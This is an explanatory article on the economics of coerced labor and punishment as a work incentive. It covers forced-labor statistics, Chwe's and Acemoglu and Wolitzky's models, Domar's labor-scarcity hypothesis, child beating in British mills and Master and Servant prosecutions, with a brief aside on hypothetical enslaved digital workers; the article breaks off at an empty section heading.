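# The economics of coerced labor and of punishment as a motive for work

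## What coerced labor is and what it means for it to pay

Coerced labor is work that people do because force, or the threat of force, keeps them from refusing it or from leaving. For most of recorded history it was ordinary. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, note that slavery and forced labor were the most common labor arrangements in most ancient civilizations, and that feudal service remained the main form of employment in Europe, outside the cities, until the nineteenth century. Economists have modeled and measured coerced labor since the 1950s, partly to find out why employers preferred it to hiring. (An employer, in what follows, is whoever directs the work and keeps the proceeds, whether a slaveholder, a landlord or the administration of a prison camp.)

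The same economics bears on whether employers would profit from the suffering of digital workers, meaning software minds that do paid work, if they came to own them. One proposed kind is the emulation, a software copy of the structure of a particular human brain. Nobody has built one. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about an economy of emulations, supposes in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that the first ones would come from scans that destroy the brains of well-paid volunteers. He says that if the law allowed slavery, one productive enslaved emulation would be enough to fill a whole slave sector with copies. Hanson and another economist, Bryan Caplan, disagree about whether emulations would be slaves at all. The argument about profit assumes that digital workers can suffer, but whether any software can is a separate question that economics can't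 help answer.

### Forms and numbers

In international law, slavery is the condition of a person over whom someone else exercises any of the powers that go with ownership. This wording dates from 1926 and survives in the statute of the International Criminal Court, as Allain recounts in *Slavery Convention*. In 1956, the United Nations' *Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery* added definitions of serfdom and debt bondage. A serf is a tenant who must live and work on another person's land, owes that person a set service, and is not free to change this status. In debt bondage, people pledge their own labor or a dependent's as security for a loan, and the lender either fails to credit the fair value of the work against the debt or sets no limit on the length and nature of the work.

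Governments also force people to work. The Forced Labour Convention of 1930 covers any work that a person has not volunteered for and does "under the menace of any penalty." It makes exceptions for military conscription and penal labor, among other things, but states abuse them. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2025) is a joint report by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the human rights group Walk Free and the UN's migration agency (IOM). Its count of forced laborers includes prisoners who must work before any trial, prisoners whom the state assigns to private companies without the prisoners' consent, conscripts who do non-military jobs, and people whom a government mobilizes for economic development.

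These forms differ in what the employer can take. A slaveholder takes the whole product and has to feed the worker out of it. A lord takes a fixed service, and the serf lives on what the remaining time yields. Hanson treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, whatever the legal category. A plantation owner typically held and used all three. A lender may want only a claim on income and let the debtor choose a job and a place to live.

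On any given day in 2021, the latest year with global figures, about 27.6 million people were in forced labor, according to Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*. Of these, 3.9 million were working for a state. The other 23.7 million were in the private economy: 17.3 million in farms, factories, homes and other workplaces, and 6.3 million in forced commercial sex. These numbers are rough, and the methods behind them differ. The estimate for adults in ordinary workplaces rests on 68 national household surveys. The researchers modeled the figures for children and for commercial sex from records of trafficking cases, and added up documented cases to get the state figure.

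The ILO estimates the profit from privately imposed forced labor at $236 billion a year. CTV News reported that this was 37 percent above the organization's estimate of a decade earlier, and that it excludes state-imposed labor because data are lacking. The average profit is about $10,000 per victim, according to an ILO officer quoted in the United Nations' *ILO / Forced Labour Report* (2024), but the amount differs widely between commercial sex and other work. Commercial sex accounts for $173 billion, or about $27,000 a year per victim, compared with under $4,000 for everyone else. Agriculture, the subject of most economic history of coerced labor, accounts for $5 billion, or about 2 percent of the total.

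The same officer described these profits as wages and livelihoods "effectively stolen from workers." If so, much of the $236 billion would otherwise have gone to the workers, and the size of the profit is weak evidence of whether force made anyone produce more.

### Output, profit and surplus

People who call slavery "productive" or "efficient" may have any of five measures in mind:

- Output per worker.
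- Output per hour of work.
- Total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted index of the labor, land and capital that went into it.
- Private profit, the value of output minus the costs that the employer bears.
- Total surplus, the value of output minus all costs, including those that fall on the workers.

These can move in opposite directions. The invented numbers below compare a free worker with a coerced one over a year, on the same land and with the same tools. "Burden" is the smallest sum for which the worker would freely accept the work and the treatment that comes with it.

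| | Free | Coerced, same hours | Coerced, longer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Value of output | $20,000 | $16,000 | $24,000 |
| Output per hour | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| Wage or keep | $17,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| Guards | $0 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| **Private profit** | **$3,000** | **$6,000** | **$12,000** |
| Burden on the worker | $12,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| **Total surplus** | **$8,000** | **−$8,000** | **−$11,000** |

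The coerced worker who works the same hours as the free one is resentful, does as little as possible, and produces a fifth less. The employer still makes twice the profit, because the $11,000 saved on pay is more than the $4,000 of lost output and the $4,000 spent on guards combined.

Total surplus is output minus the cost of guards and the burden on the worker. Wages and keep cancel out because they pass from one party to the other. The free worker comes out $5,000 ahead ($17,000 in wages less a burden of $12,000), while the coerced worker ends up $14,000 behind. Coercion therefore leaves the worker $19,000 worse off and the employer only $3,000 better off, but an employer who considers only profit will still choose it.

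Longer hours change measured productivity even when the person works no better or worse. Output per worker is now a fifth above the free level, while output per hour is still a fifth below it. Total factor productivity can be above or below the free level, depending on whether the economist counts workers or hours. Suppose labor has a weight of 0.58 in the index of inputs, the share that Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, takes from a well-known study of farms in the American South. If the economist counts workers, the inputs are the same as on the free farm and productivity is 20 percent higher. If the economist counts hours, the index rises by a factor of 1.5 to the power 0.58, or about 1.27, and productivity is 5 percent lower. Adding the guards' hours would lower it further. Neither measure accounts for how hard the person worked during each hour.

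Total surplus is the hardest of the five to measure. When a free worker accepts a wage, we can infer that the burden of the work is no greater than the wage, but we can't make that inference when the work is forced. Hornbeck and Logan (2023), in *One Giant Leap*, calculate that the end of American slavery lowered output but brought gains equivalent to a 4 to 35 percent rise in national productivity. The range is wide because the costs to the enslaved are so hard to quantify.

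The table also omits the price of the worker. An owner who bought a slave should count the interest on the purchase money as a cost. If many buyers compete, they will bid the price up until it absorbs most of the extra profit from coercion. That profit then goes to whoever captured or first sold the person, and the eventual employer may earn no more than an ordinary return.

### Where the extra profit comes from

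Lower pay is the simplest source of an owner's gain from coerced labor, and Barzel explains most of the others. A free person decides how much to work and how much to consume at the same time, and stops when the pay for another hour is no longer worth the leisure given up. An owner makes both decisions for the slave, and gains from the slave's rest only through the recovery it brings. An owner who cares only about wealth will therefore lengthen the day until the output from another hour is worth no more than the extra food it requires. The owner will also set a faster pace throughout the day than a free person would choose.

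Barzel compares a slaveholder who starved his workers to a truck owner who withheld gasoline. Harder work needs more calories, so by this reasoning we should expect slaves to eat more than free laborers do. The employer saves instead on everything that free people buy for reasons other than keeping themselves fit for work.

Longer days are only one way to get more labor from coerced workers. Barzel concedes that the evidence on daily hours in the American South is ambiguous, but finds that enslaved people worked more in other ways: children started work earlier, more women worked in the fields, disabled people did more, and working lives lasted longer. In a free family, these people stay at home or do something else when the family can afford it. Planters could also get more work over the year. In British Guiana, they got two full crops of sugar a year under slavery and went back to one after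 emancipation, when they could no longer count on a regular supply of labor.

Force can also put people in jobs and places they would not choose. Free workers want extra pay for work that is dangerous, unpleasant or in a place full of disease, and if the extra is too high, the employer gives up on the site. A slaveholder can send people there without offering them more. Barzel cites the historian Stanley Engerman's observation that healthier districts attracted more whites, which left the unhealthy ones with populations that were almost entirely black. Barzel gives a similar explanation for the large plantations, where big groups worked in close coordination at a relentless pace. Free laborers avoided these plantations even though output per worker was high enough to support good wages.

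In all of these cases, the worker could already do the work before anyone used force, but had reasons not to. The employer gains the difference between what the person could do and what they would agree to do for a wage worth paying. That difference can be small. Barzel imagines a free person with a debt so large that repaying it takes everything a slave's owner could extract. To repay it and stay alive, this person has to work as long and as hard as the slave and consume as little. Barzel argues that if supervision cost nothing, the two would produce the same output.

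### Why an employer cannot simply give orders

Most of the theory of coerced labor starts from the fact that supervision is costly. Workers find effort unpleasant, and an employer often can't see it. If he sees only a poor harvest, he can't tell whether idleness or bad weather caused it. He has to reward or punish workers for the result and hope that this affects their effort.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe two conditions that any coerced labor arrangement has to meet. The worker must prefer accepting the terms to refusing them and, after accepting, must prefer working hard to slacking.

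Whether a worker accepts depends on the outside option, which is how well off the worker would be after refusing the work or escaping from it. If the free worker in the table could get another job that also left him $5,000 ahead, no employer could hire him for less than $17,000. The coerced worker on the same hours is $14,000 behind, and stays only because refusing would be worse. Employers use much of the force to worsen the outside option. Acemoglu and Wolitzky list guards, threats against families, the confiscation of identity papers and courts that favor the employer. The ILO's guidelines add withheld wages, manipulated debts and threats of deportation, so an employer can do much of this without a weapon.

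Once a worker has taken the job, whether he works hard depends on how differently he is treated after a good result and a bad one. If he were rich, the employer could create that difference by fining him heavily whenever the harvest failed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that an employer who could levy such fines, or who could observe effort and dictate it, would get the level of effort at which the value of a little more work just equals the added burden on the worker. Force would still let the employer pay less, but it would no longer affect how hard anyone worked.

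Coerced workers, however, seldom have any wealth, so they usually cannot pay a fine, and their pay cannot fall below zero. Economists call this constraint limited liability. The employer can still motivate the worker by paying a bonus after success, which costs him money each time, or by hurting the worker after failure, which costs him nothing in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

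## When threatening pain is cheaper than paying

In *Why Were Workers Whipped?* (1990), the economist Michael Chwe used this difference in cost to show that threatening pain can be a rational choice for an employer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky recount that some earlier economists had modeled slaves as machines that turn payments and force into output. In Chwe's model, the worker decides whether to take the job and how hard to work. The employer sees only the result and can't levy fines, so he has to influence both decisions with pay and pain.

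### A worked example

Suppose a worker would have to be paid at least 4 to work hard willingly, and that hard work raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. We can measure pain in the same units, so that a pain of 5 is one he would pay 5 to avoid. Since hard work adds 0.4 to the chance of success, he will choose it only if success leaves him at least 10 better off than failure (4 divided by 0.4).

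If the worker had money, the employer could pay him 5 for success and fine him 5 for failure. The employer would then pay 4 on average (0.9 × 5 less 0.1 × 5), exactly enough to compensate the worker for his effort.

An employer who uses only pay, without fines, has to offer 10 for success. He expects to pay 9, which leaves the worker with an expected gain of 5 after subtracting the cost of his effort. This 5 is an information rent, an extra benefit the worker gets because he knows how hard he worked and the employer doesn't.

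Pain can replace the missing fine. If the worker's outside option is 0, the employer can pay 5 for success and inflict a pain of 5 for failure. The gap between the two outcomes is still 10, so the worker still works hard, and he is just willing to take the job. The employer now expects to pay 4.5, which is half of what he would spend using pay alone but a little more than with a fine, because he collects nothing when he inflicts pain.

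Now suppose the outside option is −5, perhaps because the worker would go hungry without the job. The employer can pay nothing and threaten a pain of 10 for failure. The worker expects to lose 4 in effort and 1 in pain, which is no worse than refusing.

| Outside option | Pay for success | Pain for failure | Expected pay | Expected pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
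| −5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

For each unit the outside option falls between the top and bottom rows, the employer can cut pay by one unit and add one unit of pain. A worker with an outside option of 5 won't take the job for less than an expected 9, which a bonus of 10 for success already provides. If the employer added pain, he would have to raise the pay to make up for it. Chwe therefore concludes that employers inflict pain on the poor, meaning people with bad alternatives.

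In the bottom row, the employer still hurts an obedient worker one time in ten, because hard work fails that often. He can infer that the worker did nothing wrong, since the terms make hard work the worker's best choice. But he has to carry out the threat, because a worker who expected mercy would stop working hard.

### What pain does to total surplus

If the worker would have worked hard anyway, threatening him with pain lowers the combined welfare of worker and employer. With an outside option of 0, the employer gains 4.5 by switching from pay alone to a mixture of pay and pain, while the worker loses 5. The 0.5 difference is the expected pain, which hurts the worker without benefiting the employer.

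But the threat may also get work done that the employer would not have paid for. Suppose a success is worth 20 to him. Hard work then adds 8 to the expected value of output but would cost 9 in pay, so an employer who can't use pain lets the worker take it easy and pays him nothing. With pain, hard work costs the employer only 4.5, and he demands it. Total surplus rises from 10 to 13.5, and the employer gets all of the gain because the worker ends up at 0 either way. If a success were worth 30, the employer would have paid for hard work anyway, so the threat would lower total surplus by the 0.5 of pain.

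Acemoglu and Wolitzky report that coercion typically raises efficiency in Chwe's model, while in theirs it always lowers total welfare. They trace the difference to the outside option, which is what happens to workers who refuse to work for the employer. Chwe agreed that coercing people means changing their outside option, but then assumed that the employer couldn't change it. Chwe's model therefore leaves out the profit employers can make by making refusal more painful.

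### How luck increases the pain

The example assumed that the result is a good indicator of effort. Suppose instead that hard work raises the chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.6. The worker's 4 units of effort now add 0.1 to that chance, so the gap between his payoffs from success and failure has to be 40 to make hard work worthwhile.

An employer who relies on pain alone must threaten a pain of 40, and he will inflict it on an obedient worker four times in ten. Expected pain rises from 1 to 16, partly because the punishment is harsher and partly because failures are more frequent. In general, if hard work is as unpleasant as a pain of *c* and raises the chance of success from *p* to *q*, the expected pain is (1 − *q*) × *c* / (*q* − *p*).

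Few people would accept such terms, because the worker expects to lose 20, counting his effort, and would agree only if his outside option were −20 or lower. If his outside option is −5, the employer has to use pay again, offering 15 for success and threatening a pain of 25 for failure. The employer then expects to pay 9 and inflict a pain of 10, whereas in the less noisy case he paid nothing and inflicted a pain of 1.

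If the employer could observe the worker perfectly, he could threaten a pain of slightly more than 4 for slacking and would never have to inflict it. A worker with an outside option of −5 would still work without pay. He would be only a little better off, at −4 instead of −5, even though nobody ever hits him. The number of beatings in a workplace is therefore a poor guide to how much the threat of beating matters there.

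If inflicting pain costs the employer nothing, he has no reason to weigh it against what he gains. In the noisy job, suppose the worker's outside option is −20 and a success is worth 10. The employer will insist on hard work even though it adds only 1 to expected output and leaves the worker 20 worse off in effort and pain.

### When hurting people costs the employer something

Beating workers takes someone's time, and an injured worker may be unable to work the next day. Workers may also run away or take revenge. Resentment is especially harmful where the supervisor can't see the quality of the work. Employers have less reason to avoid injuring workers when they bear little of the cost. An owner who cripples a slave loses part of what the slave would have sold for, while a mill that hires children by the week can replace an injured child at little expense.

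Xu Lee (2019), in *Costly Rewards and Punishments*, includes the employer's cost of inflicting pain. Inflicting one unit of pain costs him λ, and a unit of pay costs him 1. He pays after successes and punishes after failures, so the average cost of each is its unit cost multiplied by how often it occurs. In the original example, where hard work succeeds nine times in ten, a unit of promised pay costs him 0.9 on average and a unit of threatened pain costs 0.1λ. Threatening pain is therefore cheaper when λ is below 9. In the noisy version, the average costs are 0.6 and 0.4λ, so threatening pain is cheaper only when λ is below 1.5.

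So the conclusion that noise leads to more pain depends on pain being cheap to inflict. Suppose λ is 2, the outside option is −5, and success is valuable enough that the employer wants hard work in both versions. In the original version, the employer uses only pain, and the worker ends up at −5. In the noisy version, the employer does better by offering 40 for success and inflicting no pain, which leaves the worker 20 ahead. Xu Lee likewise finds, more generally, that a worker can lose when his effort becomes more effective, because the employer replaces rewards with punishments.

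A threat that is costly to carry out may also be a bluff. Xu Lee considers an employer who deals with the same worker repeatedly and can't bind himself in advance. Very harsh punishments are not credible, because when the time comes the employer would rather not bear the cost. Generous rewards are not credible for the same reason, and promising more of one makes the other less believable. This limits how an employer can respond to noise, which requires large punishments or large rewards.

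Large numbers can also protect workers from punishment. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (2025) models an employer who punishes people by replacing them, with each further replacement costing more than the last. The employer replaces either just enough people to make the threat work or nobody, because replacing too few costs money without changing how people behave. In one possible outcome, everybody always slacks and the employer never punishes anyone.

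Employers have alternatives to pain even when workers arrive with nothing. *Dynamic Reward Design* (2025) starts with a worker who hands over a $100 deposit and gets it back, with $5 for the work, if he follows instructions. A worker without wealth can't put down a deposit, but the employer can hold back some of his pay and keep it if he shirks or quits. Once the worker in our example had 5 in back pay, the employer could take it as the fine for a failure. This would cost the employer slightly less than the mixture of pay and pain, without physically hurting anyone.

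The Strutts, a family of English cotton manufacturers, did something like this in the early 1800s. Pollard reports in *Factory Discipline in the Industrial Revolution* (1963) that they held back one-sixth of wages for three months and paid it out after deductions for misconduct. This works only if workers stay long enough to build up back pay and trust the employer to hand it over.

### Beaten children in British factories

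Chwe applied the model to examine why employers during the industrial revolution beat child laborers but not adult ones. Pollard estimates that workers under eighteen made up 40 to 45 percent of the cotton industry's workforce, and the share was higher in silk.

In 1833 a government commission asked factory owners how they made children obey. Pollard counted the answers, leaving out vague ones such as "scolding." Dismissal came up 353 times, the threat of dismissal 48 times, fines or deductions 101 times, and corporal punishment 55 times. Only 23 firms mentioned a reward or premium, and 9 mentioned promotion or higher wages. Pollard thinks the figure for corporal punishment is obviously too low, since most owners were anxious to deny that they beat children.

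Even so, dismissal was clearly the usual threat, which fits a version of the model in which pain has a cost and employers have other options. Beating was common with apprentices, against whom, Pollard says, few other punishments were possible. Many employers gave up apprenticeship so they could threaten workers with dismissal. That threat worked well at the flax mills in Shrewsbury, which had no competitors for labor nearby, and badly whenever workers were scarce.

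Fines had less effect on boys. Samuel Miller, who managed a mill in Nottingham, told the commission that he would have preferred fining to beating, but that "fining does not answer" because it didn't keep the boys at their work. His mill used a strap on boys up to the age of thirteen or fourteen. Fines probably had less effect because parents often took the wages, so a fine fell on the parent and the child had little to lose except physical comfort.

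Other testimony is harder to explain as an employer's calculation. John Bolling, a cotton master, said that beating children could never be in the master's interest, but that he couldn't stop his spinners from doing it. Mills often left children under the direct control of adult workers on piece rates, who earned more if the children worked faster. These adults gained from beating a child, while the master bore much of the loss if the child ran away. Pollard judges that serious beatings were neither very widespread nor very effective.

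Historians still disagree about how common violence was. Kirby (2014), in *The Ill-Treatment of Working Children*, argues that the familiar picture of constant beating rests on selective evidence from early government inquiries, such as the Sadler Committee of 1831–32. An essay published by the Mises Institute, which promotes free markets, goes further, saying the later commission showed the charge of systematic cruelty to be groundless. But owners had good reason to keep quiet in that inquiry, so it is weak support for such a strong conclusion.

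According to Levene's (2019) review of his book on child workers' health, Kirby thinks corporal punishment was common only when it was needed for safety or output, or when the children were especially vulnerable, like the apprentices whom parishes sent to the mills. Kirby adds that people then accepted corporal punishment more readily than we do. Levene doubts this, because the violence in the commissioners' reports does not seem to have been condoned. But if parish apprentices did suffer most, Chwe's model would predict this, since they had few alternatives.

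### Were the children paid for being beaten?

In a 1982 article on corporal punishment and children's wages, the economist Clark Nardinelli argued that a mill known for beating would have to pay more to attract children in a competitive labor market. The child would get "compensations for the disamenity of being beaten," in a passage Perelman quotes in *More Stephen Cheung, from my Manufacturing Discontent*. On this reasoning, a mill would beat children only if the extra output was worth more than the extra wages. Similarly, in Chwe's model, when the outside option is fixed, terms that include pain must still leave the worker at least as well off as refusing.

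There is some evidence that harsh employers paid higher wages. A 1991 review of Nardinelli's book by FEE, a free-market group, quotes testimony from the period about parents who placed their children with spinners who treated them badly, "for the sake of higher wages." Evidence on whether wages generally made up for bad conditions is mixed. In *"Square Deal" or Raw Deal?*, Fishback and Kantor (1992) studied the wages of American men, women and children between 1884 and 1903. They found that pay tended to compensate fully for the risk of unemployment, but also found partial support for reformers who said that the market did not protect workers. Their study did not cover beatings or British mills.

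The economist Perelman asks whether any parent seriously believes that children would make such a calculation. Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, raises a related doubt about Nardinelli's wider account of child labor, asking how realistic it is to explain the decisions that sent young children into these workplaces as individual choices.

*Through Eyes in the Storm* (Galbi, 1996) reconstructs the story of Ellen Hootton from an official examination in Wigan in 1833, when she was ten. By her own account, she had started in a spinning mill before she was eight. On weekdays she worked from half past five in the morning until eight at night. Her mother, a weaver, took her wages. The mother's own earnings had fallen to 3 shillings a week, while a girl who could manage two sides of a spinning machine earned 3 shillings and sixpence.

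Ellen couldn't keep up and ran away many times. Her mother brought her back each time. The mother beat her and asked the overlooker, who supervised the room, to discipline her as he would his own child. He beat her too, and once tied iron weights to her back and made her walk up and down. The mother wept when she talked about it, but she badly needed the money, and Galbi does not think she was unfeeling.

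Here the parent accepted the terms and the child suffered the pain. If a mill paid extra for beating children, the extra went to the parent, and a parent who cared less about the pain than the child did would accept less than the child would have wanted. The alternatives that mattered were also the mother's, because the child could refuse only by running away, and she closed off that option. We can't tell from one family how common this was, but the case shows that a child's presence in a mill is no evidence that the wage made up for the beatings.

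Economists have told similar stories about adults. *Factory Discipline* (Clark, 1994) argues that such discipline succeeded mainly by getting more effort out of workers than they would freely have given. Clark thinks workers lacked the self-control to earn more on their own, and in effect hired capitalists to make them work harder. The economist Steven Cheung told of men who towed boats along Chinese rivers and hired someone to whip them, so that none could leave the pulling to the others. The political scientist Michael Munger was still citing the story as a famous example in 2018. *Did Chinese laborers on the Yangtze pay someone to whip them* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls the story "evidence free."

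Chwe's article itself discusses the dangers of rational-choice modeling, which explains what people do as the best choice open to each of them. The boat pullers illustrate one danger: readers can mistake a model showing that people might have agreed to a whipping for evidence that they did. Perelman points to another danger with the example of destitute people in China, Japan and Russia who sometimes sold themselves into slavery. Even where their consent was real, he takes it as a sign that they had no other choice.

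## How workers' alternatives determine the use of force

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model adds what Chwe's leaves out: an employer who can spend money on making refusal more painful.

### How much force to buy

In the model, an employer who has found a worker decides how much force, *g*, to prepare. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this force "guns". A worker who refuses the job suffers a harm of *g* before he gets away, so his outside option falls from ū to ū − *g*. The guns cost the employer ηχ(*g*), where χ gets steeper as *g* grows, so each additional unit costs more than the one before. η is low where force is cheap, for instance because slavery is legal.

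The employer also offers terms. If the worker accepts, he chooses his effort *a*, which is the probability that the work succeeds. This effort is as unpleasant to him as losing *c*(*a*), and *c*′(*a*) is the rate at which the unpleasantness grows as he works harder. As in Chwe's model, the employer sees only the result, and inflicting pain costs him nothing. The best terms for getting effort *a* are:

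- Pay after success: (1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) + *c*(*a*) + ū − *g*
- Pain after failure: *ac*′(*a*) − *c*(*a*) − ū + *g*

The pay for success and the pain for failure add up to *c*′(*a*), the gap between the two outcomes that makes the worker choose this much effort. On average he ends up with ū − *g*, so he is just willing to accept. One more unit of guns lets the employer cut the pay by one unit and add one unit of pain, which leaves the gap unchanged.

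The employer saves that unit of pay only when the work succeeds, which happens with probability *a*. He therefore buys guns until the last unit costs as much as it saves on average:

ηχ′(*g*) = *a*

Suppose *g* units of guns cost 0.09*g*², so that an additional unit costs about 0.18*g*. An employer who wants success nine times in ten will buy 5 units for a total of 2.25, while one who accepts success half as often will buy 2.5 units.

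Force and effort rise together. A worker who tries hard succeeds often, so the employer has to pay him often and saves more by using force to cut his pay. Force also makes hard work cheaper for the employer, so he demands more of it.

In the earlier example, lowering the worker's outside option from 0 to −5 saves the employer an expected 4.5 in pay, so he will use force if it costs less than that. If it costs 2.25, he gains 2.25. An employer who accepted low effort would pay the worker nothing even without force, so force would save him nothing.

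In the model, employers use less force on workers with better alternatives, even though these workers have more reason to leave. They are more expensive to motivate, so the employer asks for less effort. They then succeed less often, so he pays them less often and has less to gain from force. When a worker's alternatives improve, he benefits both because he could do better elsewhere and because his employer uses less force.

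More valuable output, by contrast, leads the employer to demand more effort and buy more guns. A coerced worker is therefore worse off with a more productive employer, even if that employer pays more after a success. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that a market in slaves harms the slaves, because it moves them to more productive owners. They also point out that coerced workers have a reason to learn skills they could use elsewhere and to avoid becoming more useful to their current employer.

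### Why output rises and total surplus falls

Suppose a success is worth 10 to the employer. Hard work adds 4 to expected output. Without guns, it costs the employer 4.5 in pay, so he doesn't ask for it. With guns, it costs him only the 2.25 he spends on the guns.

| | Without guns | With guns |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's outside option | 0 | −5 |
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected output | 5 | 9 |
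| Expected pay | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of guns | 0 | 2.25 |
| **Private profit** | **5** | **6.75** |
| Worker's position | 0 | −5 |
| **Total surplus** | **5** | **1.75** |

Output rises by 80 percent and profit by 35 percent, while total surplus falls by almost two-thirds.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that guns always lower total surplus in their model. If the employer gave up his guns but still asked for the same effort, the worker would gain *g*, while the employer would lose only *a* × *g* in extra pay, which is less than *g*, and would no longer have to buy guns. Total surplus would therefore rise. The employer might then change the effort he asked for, but only if this raised his profit, and the worker would still end up at ū, so total surplus could only rise further.

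If guns are cheap enough, the employer will demand so much effort that the last bit of work is worth less than the burden it puts on the worker. He does this because the worker has no money, so work is the only thing of value the employer can take from him.

Chwe gets a more favorable result because he compares employers who can threaten pain for failure with employers who can't. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that all employers can make that threat, and compare employers who have guns with those who don't. In the earlier case, the threat of pain raised total surplus to 13.5. If the employer then spent 2.25 to push the worker's outside option from 0 down to −5, total surplus would fall to 10.75.

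### Scarce labor

Domar (1970), in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*, argued that a shortage of labor often led to bondage, although it ought to help workers if better alternatives protect them. From the late fifteenth century, Russia fought long wars and could not support its soldiers out of taxes, so the government gave them land. But land was plentiful and peasants were scarce. The shortage grew worse after 1552, when conquests along the Volga opened up better soil and drew people away from the center. Landowners competed fiercely for the peasants who stayed. Russian peasants were still free in 1550 but had become serfs by 1650.

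Domar's explanation starts with a country where anyone can farm good land for free. A hired worker won't work for less than he could produce on his own farm, and a landowner who pays him that much has nothing left. Landowners can live off other people's work only if the government stops the peasants from leaving. A country can therefore have any two of free land, free peasants, and landowners who do not work, but never all three.

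Free land alone does not create serfdom. The American North had plenty of it and became a region of family farms. Domar treated the government's choice as outside his model, and admitted that he therefore couldn't predict whether a fall in population would help or harm peasants. Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* later put the hypothesis into a formal model in which the outcome also depends on farming technology and on who initially owns the land.

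The hardest case for Domar's hypothesis is the Black Death. The plague reached England in 1348 and left far more land per worker, but serfdom did not return. Domar conceded that his hypothesis was "of little value" here. He suggested that landowners could not unite behind restrictions because those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other landowners. He also considered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but found that English wool exports fell by 27 percent between 1350 and 1400.

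Some historians had concluded the opposite from the plague. They argued that the scarcity of labor freed the serfs by giving them better places to go, particularly the towns. The historian Robert Brenner objected that landlords in Eastern Europe imposed more serfdom when the population fell.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model can produce both outcomes because labor scarcity has two opposing effects. When there are fewer workers, output falls and its price rises, so effort is worth more and employers use more force. But wages also rise in the places workers might escape to, which leads employers to use less force. Whether force increases or decreases depends on which effect is larger. In Eastern Europe, population fell while Western demand for grain was high, and the towns were few and weak. In Western Europe, the towns offered serfs an alternative. This is a plausible reading of the history,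 but Acemoglu and Wolitzky do not test it.

Escape is also worth less when the runaway may end up with another coercive employer. If the chance is one-half, each unit of force that the average employer uses lowers the outside option of workers elsewhere by one unit. If the chance is 0.8, the reduction is four units. Force by some employers therefore makes force more profitable for others. An earlier version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's paper mentions that scarcity can also protect workers because employers who must buy guns before finding anyone to coerce will buy fewer if workers are hard to find.

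Some direct evidence for Domar's side comes from within Eastern Europe. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) summarizes a study of more than 11,000 Bohemian villages in 1757. After controlling for other influences, the researchers found more intense serfdom where there was more land per worker.

### When free labor is cheap

Domar also worked out when bondage stops being worthwhile. An owner who cares only about profit will free a slave if a free worker's extra output is worth more than the extra cost of hiring him. In the first table, the free worker produced $4,000 more than the coerced worker in the same hours but cost $7,000 more, so the owner would prefer to hire a free worker only if the free wage fell below $14,000.

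As population grows and land runs short, the wage of free workers falls toward subsistence, which an owner has to provide for a slave anyway. Force then saves the owner almost nothing on pay, and hired workers are less trouble. In Domar's account, slaves then "become free provided they stay poor," and landowners live on the rent of their land. This fits Western Europe up to about 1300, where serfdom declined while population grew. The same reasoning would apply to digital workers if cheap copying drove their wages down to the cost of running them.

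In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a worker with worse alternatives suffers more coercion if the value of output is held fixed. General poverty ends coercion in Domar's crowded country because an additional worker there produces little more than he eats, so an owner has little to take from him.

The argument also assumes that owners can't get much more work out of a slave than a hired man would do. In the first table, the coerced worker on longer hours brought in a $12,000 profit. A free worker on ordinary hours would match this only at a wage of $8,000, but he wouldn't take the job for less than $12,000. This advantage of force shrinks if free people are so poor that they have to work just as long to survive, like Barzel's debtor.

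### Prosecuting workers who quit

Researchers can use British records to test whether employers use more force when labor becomes more valuable. Until 1875, it was a crime for workers in Britain to leave before their contract ended. Under an 1823 act, courts could sentence them to three months of hard labor. From 1867, courts started with a fine but could still jail workers who didn't pay or refused to go back. Naidu and Yuchtman (2011), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, report more than 10,000 prosecutions a year under these Master and Servant laws between 1858 and 1875, more than for petty theft. Typically, a justice of the peace threatened the worker with prison, and the worker agreed to return.

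Naidu and Yuchtman followed 219 districts in England and Wales over those 18 years. When the price of an industry's product rose, they checked whether prosecutions increased more in places where the industry was located. The average district had 48 prosecutions a year. A 25 percent price rise added about 7 in coal-producing counties, 16 in iron-producing counties, and 10 in the county with the largest share of textile workers. Prosecutions for vagrancy and begging, which the police brought, did not change with these prices. This makes it less likely that the courts had simply become stricter.

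After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875, wages rose slightly more in counties where employers had prosecuted more. In most of the simpler estimates, wages rose about 1 percent more in a county with 70 percent more prosecutions per person. The difference was smaller in estimates that account for the previous year's wage. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced all the regression tables in the published version of the study.

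The response to prices is what Acemoglu and Wolitzky would predict, but Naidu and Yuchtman think the law may also have helped some workers. Workers entered these contracts by choice, and some asked for long ones because they wanted secure work during slumps. An employer could promise this only if workers would stay when wages rose elsewhere, and the threat of prison made their promise to stay believable. On this view, workers got higher but less steady pay after the repeal in 1875, and some may have been worse off. Unions still fought for the repeal, partly, Naidu and Yuchtman argue, because employers could also use the law against union activity.

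So force can benefit both sides when it holds people to a bargain they chose, but it can't in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, because the employer uses it to impose the bargain.

Landowners in Puerto Rico also used more coercion when coffee prices rose in the mid-nineteenth century. Saleh's *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion of Labor* cites this as part of the ample evidence that trade booms can increase coercion.

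### Closing off the alternatives in the West Indies

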